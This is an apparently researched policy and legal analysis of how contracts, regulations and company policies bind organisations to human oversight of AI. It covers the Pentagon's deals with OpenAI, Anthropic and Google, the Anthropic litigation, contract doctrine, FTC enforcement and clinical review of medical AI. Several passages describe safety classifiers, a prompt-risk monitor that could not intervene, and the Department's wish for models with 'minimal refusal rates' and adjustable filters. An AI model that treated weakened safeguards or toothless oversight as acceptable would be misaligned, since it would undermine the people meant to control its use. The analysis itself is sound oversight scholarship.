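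The Pentagon's counter-offer is known only second-hand. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Michael describing a term under which the Department would "ensure appropriate human oversight is in place", monitor the system and "retain the ability to override or disable" it. The words "as appropriate" follow after an ellipsis. According to the post, Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole, since the Department would not have to keep an override that it judged inappropriate, for example because an enemy might hijack it.

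This offer is stronger than the clause OpenAI signed in one respect, because the Department would commit to providing oversight in every case, not only where an existing rule requires it. But the Department would also decide how much oversight was appropriate, so the commitment might mean very little in practice. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said the new wording "made virtually no progress" on either of its concerns. Drawing partly on private sources, thezvi adds that the Department later agreed to drop most uses of "as appropriate". By that account, the talks failed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, and the two sides had probably come close to agreeing on weapons.

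### The reported Google clause

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The rest of the wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, whose report Reuters could not verify.

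eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces a clause in which the parties agree that Google's system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. The sentence ends with a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control". This clause may be broader than OpenAI's because the mention of target selection might cover software that picks targets for people to strike. Whether it applies also doesn't depend on another policy. On one natural reading of the grammar, though, the clause would permit mass surveillance too, provided that humans oversaw it appropriately.

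The larger weakness is the verb "should not", which people usually use to give advice, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* treats the sentence as advisory. The contract also reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google describes its terms as standard industry practice, and says it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

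The four wordings differ most in their trigger and in who can check that the Department has complied:

| Part of the clause | OpenAI | Anthropic's prohibition | Pentagon's offer to Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the text | Published extract | Court order | Second-hand quotation | Press report |
| Trigger | Law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Any lethal autonomous warfare | Every use, on its face | Autonomous weapons, including target selection |
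| Standard | Whatever those rules require | None needed, as the use is banned | "Appropriate" oversight | "Appropriate" oversight and control |
| Reviewer | Not named | None needed | Not named | Not named |
| Exceptions and waivers | Any that Department policy allows | From Anthropic, by Michael's account | Where the Department finds them appropriate | None reported |
| Power to amend | The Department can rewrite its policy, with disputed effect | Not the Department alone | The Department decides what is appropriate | The Department decides what is appropriate |
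| Who can check | OpenAI in part, through its own systems | Nobody at Anthropic | The Department | The Department |

### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI does not rest its case on the clause alone. It argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, Anthropic's included, because several layers protect the red lines:

- OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, and does not install them on "edge devices" such as drones. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device.
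- OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests. It need not supply a model without them, and it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and flag or block some of them. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
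- The contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", by OpenAI's account, so a later change of policy would not loosen it.
- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. The company adds that it does not expect this to happen.

OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic has merit. The California court described Anthropic's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security users had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic's written ban was much stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing what the Department does.

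The cloud restriction rules out less than OpenAI suggests. A model in a data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still choose targets for a connected drone and send it orders. A large model would probably be used this way anyway. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made little difference for this reason.

The safety stack matters more. Tillipman thinks it may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, since software can stop a forbidden use as it happens and a contract term can't. But she asks which provision would take precedence if the safety stack blocked a use that the "all lawful purposes" term allows. Hegseth's memo suggests the Department would favour the "all lawful purposes" term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told staff he hopes the company's models will be good enough that the government works with it "even if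 our safety stack annoys them". He expects at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the Department wants, so the safeguard depends on how much better OpenAI's models are than the alternatives.

Enforcing this clause by software has a more basic problem. A classifier can detect a request to direct an armed drone, but it can't determine from the request whether Department policy requires human control in that case or whether an operator has approved the target. OpenAI could block all such requests, but it would then be enforcing its own red line, which is stricter than the contract, and the Department could object that it had paid for every lawful use.

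### Who interprets the terms, and how late a remedy comes

Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's agreement instead refers to legal authorities and Department policies, and Tillipman's main criticism is that the Department is the first to interpret both. She thinks the government accepted this arrangement because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable a system during an operation. If the company and the Department disagree about whether a rule requires human control, the operation goes ahead on the Department's interpretation.

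The supplier can object afterwards, but under an ordinary federal contract it usually has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money. Many AI deals appear to be "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements outside the main procurement rules. The statute on contract disputes does not cover them, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If a larger contractor has built the model into its own product, the developer's remedies may depend on a separate agreement with that contractor.

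Terminating the contract has the same defect, because the supplier withdraws only after the forbidden use has happened. The supplier may not even be able to withdraw. Hegseth warned Anthropic in February that the Department might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until the administration had a replacement.

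These criticisms also apply to Anthropic's wording. An outright ban on autonomous warfare would have been easier to interpret, but a court would have taken just as long to enforce it. Clear wording still helps before a dispute begins, because a Department lawyer has less room to approve a doubtful use under "no lethal autonomous warfare" than under "where Department policy requires".

### The Pentagon's case

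The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the President and the American people would decide instead. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He writes that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that if a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure the system will work.

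Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. The executive had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the California court found no evidence that the company could have switched off a deployed model.

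Some critics of military AI share part of the Pentagon's view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that she was worried about private companies making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

This is a good argument against the telephone call that Michael described, because a commander under fire should not have to ask a company for permission. It is weaker against a fixed prohibition, because the Department knows about the prohibition before it signs and can buy a different model for its autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

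The appeal to elected government doesn't fit the OpenAI clause very well either. Congress is elected too, but the clause also defers to "Department policy", which an appointed secretary can change without a vote. Tillipman agrees with the Pentagon that suppliers should not settle these questions, and would leave them to Congress and the courts.

### What the released contracts show

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to the article, the papers start with agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each for prototypes worth up to $200 million. Later amendments expanded the work, but the government blacked out much of the text.

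The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The section might contain a stricter rule than the published extract, or it might place no duty on the Department at all. None of the released documents for Google or xAI has such a section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks, which might contain one.

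Under the amendment, OpenAI's engineers will help government employees set up and use the system, and may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but the unredacted text describes their job as helping the customer. An engineer could do both, and one at a command might well notice misuse, but nothing in the unredacted text gives that engineer the power to stop it.

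The most disputed passage, in a version of the contract numbered P00003, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI agreed to the contents of a version with that number. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft.

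OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. By its account the Department proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Department took it out. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final version. The Department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. It had not released the correct document when The Intercept published, and the government redacted the matching section of the 27 February amendment. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

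It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted those words. But OpenAI itself says the Department proposed them, so there is little doubt that the Department wanted models that rarely refuse. That matters for OpenAI's claim that its safety stack makes up for a permissive clause, because refusing requests is one of the main things a safety stack does.

### How the Anthropic dispute stands

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. He formally did so on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

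The Department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She accepted that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

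On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one for the Department under a broader 2018 law. The majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

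If the ruling stands, suppliers will find it harder to secure a minimum of human oversight by contract, because insisting on one could cost them far more than the contract is worth. The majority's reasoning might also apply to technical safeguards. Anthropic had argued that it could not shut down a deployed model, and the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. OpenAI has more direct control, since it runs its models itself and can update the classifiers around them. A classifier that blocked a lawful military request would seem to "deny" the system's function in much the same sense. The Department agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and has not threatened the company with a designation, so the risk remains theoretical.

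On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

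## Can an organisation be held to a rule that it can rewrite?

US law generally makes an organisation follow its own rule while the rule is in force, but seldom stops it from rewriting the rule for the future. However, a contract can tie a party to a policy as it stood on a given date, and a regulator can act against a company that changes its published policy without properly telling its customers.

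OpenAI believes that its contract ties the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing. A user on X asked whether "applicable law" in the contract meant the law at signing or at the time of use. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI had intended it to mean the law at signing.

### The argument that the contract freezes nothing

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not do what OpenAI intended. They read "all lawful purposes" as a dynamic reference, one that changes with the law. They cite the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that is not itself binding but that judges often follow. Section 264 excuses a party when a government order makes it impracticable to carry out a contract. In their commentary, the drafters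 call it a basic assumption that the law will not intervene in this way when performance is due. Howard and Versweyveld infer that an act should be judged by the law in force on the day someone does it.

Their main example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). In 1871 the railroad settled an injury claim by giving the Mottleys free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring theirs, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the old agreement. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could escape a law by signing contracts before Congress passed it. Another of their examples is *Stone v. Mississippi*. In 1867 a company obtained a state charter to run lotteries, and the state banned them a year later. The company lost because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect the public.

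Howard and Versweyveld also note that the published text has no freezing clause, or stabilisation clause, which would provide that only the law in force at signing governs the agreement. Foreign investors sometimes negotiate one. A mining company, for example, may fear that the host state will raise its taxes once the mine is open. Howard and Versweyveld argue that nobody would need such a clause if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. The experts they consulted could not recall seeing one in a US government contract.

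### What a new law can and cannot override

*Mottley* and *Stone* show that a new statute overrides a contract when it forbids what the contract requires. The worry about the Pentagon is instead that the Department will relax its policy and permit something the old policy ruled out. A party can decline to do what the law permits without breaking the law, and many contracts require this, as when a lease forbids smoking in a flat where smoking is legal. If the Department had promised to keep an operator in charge of certain weapons, it could still keep that promise after repealing the directive. Congress would override the promise only if it passed a statute that required the Department to remove the operator.

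The parties could therefore adopt a dated policy as a private standard. They might write that the Department will use the system in weapons only in accordance with Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on 25 January 2023, whether or not the Department later amends it". This static reference is much more modest than a clause meant to freeze the law, because Congress could still legislate and the Department could still change the rules for every other supplier's system.

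Howard and Versweyveld call *United States v. Winstar Corp.* the case most directly on point, but the government lost it. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings banks, known as thrifts, to take over failing ones, but had too little cash to pay the buyers. Instead, they let the buyers count "goodwill", an accounting entry for the gap between the failed thrift's debts and its assets, towards their required capital reserves. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the case for having too little capital.

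In *United States v. Winstar Corp*, the government argued that its documents had only described current policy and had promised nothing. Howard and Versweyveld similarly read the Pentagon contract's sentence about the directive as a statement of fact. Justice Souter (1996) found the government's reading "fundamentally implausible". The contracts expressly incorporated the regulators' resolutions and letters. Without the promised treatment, one of the buyers, Glendale, would have been immediately insolvent by about $460 million, and no sensible buyer would have relied on a policy that regulators could change. Congress remained free to change the law, but the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise.

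Some of what Howard and Versweyveld take from *Winstar* looks different in context. They are right that Souter read one thrift's agreement to comply with all "applicable statutes" as a duty to obey future laws. But he added that nothing in the clause stopped the thrift from claiming that the new law put the government in breach. They also quote his remark that a contract to adjust the risk of legislative change "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty", as a sign that courts would reject a freezing clause. Souter made the remark to explain why the thrifts' contracts were valid. He also cited the same commentary on section 264 for the point that a party may take on a duty that survives a change in the law. Courts usually treat that as a duty to pay damages, not to break the new law.

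The government can also invoke the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it as a contracting party from the effects of its "public and general" acts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the government lost money when a federal rail embargo delayed the shipment, and he recovered nothing. Souter would have denied this defence where a substantial part of an act's effect is to release the government from its own contracts, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. A general revision of the weapons directive might therefore qualify, but one aimed mainly at the AI companies' terms would be harder to defend.

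### When the government rewrites its own side of the bargain

In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court interpreted offshore oil leases that had static and dynamic references in the same section. The leases were subject to existing regulations, to certain future regulations under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, and to "all other applicable" statutes and regulations. Because the parties had expressly mentioned future regulations in one place, the Court concluded that "all other applicable" covered only rules that already existed. The government therefore broke the leases when it followed a separate, later statute that delayed drilling off North Carolina, and it had to return the $156 million that two oil companies had paid. "Applicable" is therefore not always dynamic, as Howard and Versweyveld suggest, because the rest of the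 contract can fix its meaning.

*Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (Judge Dyk, 2014) dealt with the dynamic part of nearly the same lease. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department changed how companies had to calculate the worst spill their wells could cause. Among other changes, they had to assume that oil would flow for 120 days instead of 30. The bond that two companies had to post rose from $35 million to $150 million. They sued and lost because the lease expressly subjected them to future regulations under the offshore-lands statute, and the Department had acted under that statute. By signing a lease with a dynamic reference, they had accepted the risk that the other party would rewrite the rules at their expense.

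The closest precedent for OpenAI is probably *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993), a case about satellite launches. In December 1985 NASA agreed to use its "best efforts" to launch ten of Hughes's satellites on the space shuttle. Challenger exploded the next month, and President Reagan then decided that the shuttle would stop carrying most commercial satellites. The government relied on a general clause, quoted in the opinion, that NASA would provide launches to the extent consistent with US law and "published policy". But a more specific clause incorporated a government policy from 1982. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract claims, held that the specific clause prevailed, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. The change of policy could therefore put the government in breach. The Federal Circuit decided *American Satellite Co. v. U.S.* (1993),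 which concerned another company with the same terms, on the same day.

In *Hughes*, the executive branch rewrote its own policy and the government was still liable under the old one. The company never got its remaining launches on the shuttle, but in 2001 Judge Rader affirmed an award to it of $102,680,625.

### The date is in the wrong sentence

In OpenAI's published clause, the directive's date appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Because the drafters dated one reference and not the other, a court might well conclude, by reasoning like that in *Mobil Oil*, that they meant the undated one to refer to the policy in force at the time.

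OpenAI therefore has a fair argument that the Department must keep testing weapons as the 2023 directive requires, but a much weaker one that the Department must keep the 2023 rule on human judgment. Mulligan's account of what the company intended would not help much, because courts generally read a contract as a reasonable reader would, unless both sides shared some other meaning.

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, casts doubt on even the testing sentence. The writers believe that later clauses don't automatically override the opening permission for "all lawful purposes". *Hughes* partly answers this, since the judges there let a specific clause with a date prevail over a general one about law and policy. But a court would first have to accept that the testing sentence is a promise and not a description.

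Parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published could change this analysis. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman finds that the dated citation gives limited support to OpenAI's reading. She would look for wording that adopts the rules "as in effect on" a particular date. If the full contract has such wording, the Department would remain bound by those rules even if it later changed its own policy.

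A court would also have to find a remedy. Hughes could point to the higher cost of launching its satellites on other rockets, and the thrifts could point to their lost capital. If the Department let an OpenAI model direct armed drones without an operator, people near the drones would be in danger, but OpenAI might not lose any money. Tillipman still sees some value in repeating a legal duty in a contract. For example, OpenAI generally could not sue over a stranger's constitutional right to privacy, but it could complain that the Department had broken its agreement with OpenAI.

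### Promises that leave everything to the promisor

In contract law, an illusory promise is one that commits its maker to nothing. "I will pay you $500 if I feel like it" is an example, because the speaker can refuse to pay and still keep their word. American courts enforce a bargain only if each side gives something for the other's promise. Lawyers call this consideration, and an illusory promise does not count as consideration.

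A duty to involve a human "wherever our policy requires it" is close to an illusory promise if the organisation can change its policy at any moment. It is not quite illusory, because the organisation has to follow the policy until it changes it. Even if the term were illusory, the rest of the contract would normally survive, because the Pentagon gives OpenAI other things of value, such as payment. The doctrine also wouldn't give OpenAI a stronger restriction, because a court that finds a promise illusory declines to enforce it, or sometimes the promise given in return, rather than improving it.

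Courts have worked out when a rule binds an organisation that can rewrite it in disputes over employers' arbitration policies, which require staff to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Many employers reserve a right to amend these policies. In *Dumais v. American Golf Corp.* (2002), a federal appeals court found an arbitration agreement illusory because the employer could change it however and whenever it liked. The Texas Supreme Court upheld an amendable policy in *In re Halliburton Co.* (2002), where amendments could not affect a dispute the company already knew about and the company had to give ten days' notice before ending the policy. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court applied Texas law and ruled against an employer that could make changes retroactively.

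These cases suggest that an organisation can make a real promise and still keep the power to rewrite the rule, if it gives notice and leaves past cases alone. The invented bank raised its threshold for human approval of loans from $20,000 to $100,000. If it had promised borrowers 30 days' notice and no retroactive changes, someone who applied for $50,000 the day before the announcement could insist on a human decision, but someone who applied for the same amount two months later could not. The promise would be real, but it would not guarantee future applicants any minimum level of human oversight.

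Courts can also enforce a vague promise by reading a duty into it. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave the businessman Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements, and he agreed to pay her half the profits. Wood had not expressly promised to try to sell any, but New York's highest court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise the designer might have earned nothing.

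Each party to an American contract owes the other a duty of good faith and fair dealing in carrying it out. A party with discretion under the contract may not use that discretion to deprive the other of what it bargained for. If the Department changed its policy so that a model could direct a strike, and changed it back the next morning, OpenAI could argue that the Department had acted in bad faith.

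The duty of good faith protects the original bargain and cannot add to it. When the *Century* companies invoked it, Dyk held that it could not help them because the lease expressly authorised the change. According to an earlier decision that Dyk cites, the government may be liable if it designs an action specifically to take back the benefits it had promised. OpenAI is in a slightly better position than the oil companies because its published clause does not expressly authorise the Department to weaken its own policy. But revising the directive for all weapons, for genuine military reasons, would probably not count as bad faith.

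### When an agency breaks its own rules

Administrative law, like contract, can oblige an organisation to follow its own rules. Under the *Accardi* doctrine, a US federal agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force, even if no statute required it to adopt them. The doctrine is named after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The government wanted to deport Joseph Accardi, and regulations required an immigration appeals board to use its own judgment about whether to suspend the deportation. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had effectively decided the case in advance by circulating a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations remained in place, and gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation.

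The doctrine does not stop an agency from changing the regulation. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Attorney General had issued a regulation that gave the Watergate special prosecutor power to contest the President's claims of secrecy. The justices observed that the Attorney General could amend or revoke the regulation, but it bound the executive branch because nobody had done so. The prosecutor could therefore pursue the White House tapes in court.

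Amending most regulations takes time because the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice, and people can challenge that choice in court. Military functions and general statements of policy are exempt from this procedure, so the Department of Defense can replace its weapons directive by signing a new one.

Internal documents also bind an agency less firmly than regulations do. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official did not advise a woman to file a written application, although the agency's claims manual required this advice. She lost some benefits as a result, but the Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded conversations without the approval their agency's rules required, and the Court let prosecutors use the recordings. Yet in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Court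 had held an agency to a procedure in its internal manual because the procedure affected individuals' rights. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a court should hold the Department to Directive 3000.09, which binds the Department's own staff but is mainly about how they develop and use weapons.

Courts apply *Accardi* to the armed forces, mostly in personnel cases, such as when a service discharges someone without following its own procedure. Even in these cases, some courts first use a test from *Mindes v. Seaman* (1971) to weigh how much a ruling would interfere with military work.

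Combat is different, because the main statute for suing federal agencies excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and the owners sued, denying any link to terrorism. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), because deciding it would have meant second-guessing the President's decision to attack. Someone who claimed that a drone had fired without "appropriate" human judgment would very likely face the same obstacle. So the directive may be binding inside the Department but unenforceable in court by anyone outside it.

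### When a company changes its published policy

The *Accardi* doctrine applies to government agencies, not to companies. A private company that breaks its own published policy is more likely to face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If an online lender advertises that a person reviews every refusal, and software sends out refusals that nobody has reviewed, the FTC has a straightforward case. It doesn't need a law requiring human review, because the case rests on the lender's own claim.

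The lender can usually drop its promise of human review for new customers, because the FTC Act does not generally require a company to keep offering it. The lender must stop advertising the old policy and should tell people clearly about the new one. A promise never to change the policy might be different, but few companies make one.

Retroactive changes are riskier. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged in 2004 that the company had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly amending their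 terms to allow wider use of customers' data could also be unfair or deceptive. By the same logic, our online lender should not withdraw human review from people who applied while the lender still promised it.

The sum in the Gateway case was tiny because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Its stronger tool is the order that a company accepts when it settles. The order often lasts 20 years, and the company can't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its privacy policy. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

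Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Most states have similar laws that let them sue, but they often have to show that the deception cost them money. This is hard to show for human oversight, because an applicant refused by software would have to prove that a loan officer might have decided differently. The FTC also has no authority over banks, which answer to financial regulators with their own penalties. If a company promises human review only "where our policy requires it" and doesn't publish the policy, consumers have little to rely on, and the promise is hard to prove false unless the company has no such policy at all.

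### Who can change each commitment, and who can enforce it

The table gives the usual position in the United States. A contract or statute can provide otherwise.

| Commitment | Who may change it | Notice | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress | A public vote | The government, or people whom the law allows to sue |
| Agency regulation | The agency | Usually a public proposal and comments, but not for military functions | People whom a breach of the regulation harms |
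| Internal military directive | The Department | None to the public; Congress within 30 days for the weapons directive | Sometimes service members, in personnel cases; almost nobody over combat |
| Contract that adopts a policy as of a fixed date | Both parties together | Whatever they agree | Either party, usually for money |
| Contract that refers to a policy as it changes | The party that owns the policy | None, unless the contract requires it | The other party, if the policy's owner breaks the current version or changes it in bad faith |
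| Published company policy | The company, for future dealings | Clear notice to customers | The FTC and state authorities; consumers under many state laws |
| FTC order against a company | The FTC, or a court if the order is a court's | A formal request to change the order | The federal government |

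## When must a clinician review what a medical AI decides?

In the United States, the clearest legal duty to have a clinician review an AI system's output applies when a health insurer wants to refuse payment on medical grounds. Hospitals and doctors mostly decide how closely to check AI that advises doctors. A few systems may act without a clinician, on terms a regulator has approved. A much older national rule limits how many cervical smear slides one person may read in a day, and it is one of the few minimum standards for human review that set a number.

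### Software that advises a clinician

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria:

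- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient;
- its developer intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software.

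The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it draws on and how it performed in studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A program that lists approved treatments based on a patient's asthma diagnosis and age can qualify if the doctor can see where the list came from.

FDA doubts that a doctor can do this in a hurry. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and the agency thinks they do so even more when they have no time to consider anything else. It therefore treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion. For example, FDA does not plan to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking and blood results. The agency would regulate the same program if it predicted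 an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A developer whose software warns that a patient may deteriorate within three days has to guess whether the term applies.

The 2026 revision also relaxed FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally fails the third criterion, because FDA sees it as directing the doctor's judgment. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible when there is one right answer, but the developer must first judge whether there is, and a doctor who sees one option has less reason to think about others.

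None of this requires a doctor to review anything. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, much as the Pentagon's weapons directive concerns what a weapon's design allows. FDA mainly regulates companies that make and sell devices, and federal law largely leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states that license them. If the label on a treatment-planning program tells doctors to review, revise and finalise every plan, a hospital could still give each doctor forty plans an hour to sign. The developer's intention would not have changed, so the software would probably remain outside FDA's device rules. A patient could sue for malpractice only after being harmed by a bad plan, though the threat of a lawsuit gives the hospital a reason to be careful.

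The exclusion exempts software from FDA review partly because a doctor can check it, but no FDA rule requires the doctor to do so. Software that counts as a device gets more scrutiny before it goes on sale. Its label may describe a human reader as part of its intended use, but the hospital still decides how much time that reader gets.

### What hospitals decide for themselves

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, is the obvious candidate to set a common minimum. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). That September they published their first guidance, which the Coalition for Health AI (2025) describes as "internal governance" for health systems.

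According to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025), the guidance has seven elements, which cover matters such as privacy, data security, safety reporting, bias and staff training. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that, under the guidance, a hospital should have policies on testing an AI tool on its own patients, monitoring it and using it. But the guidance is voluntary, as the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and its recommendations are high-level so that any hospital can adapt them.

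Each hospital therefore decides what triggers a review, what standard applies and who does the review. Suppose two hospitals buy the same software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One requires a doctor to examine the patient within 30 minutes of every alert. The other lets a nurse dismiss alerts from a screen and reviews the dismissals once a quarter. Both could follow the guidance by having a written policy, training their staff and monitoring the tool.

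There are good reasons to let hospitals set some of their own rules. A model that works well in a city teaching hospital may do badly among the older patients of a rural one, and only local testing will show it. A small hospital may also have no doctor free at night to answer every alert. But the guidance sets no external standard for judging a hospital's rules, like FINRA's requirement that brokerage firms' procedures be "reasonably designed". The Joint Commission and the Coalition planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a certification programme, though certification would also be voluntary.

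### Insurance denials

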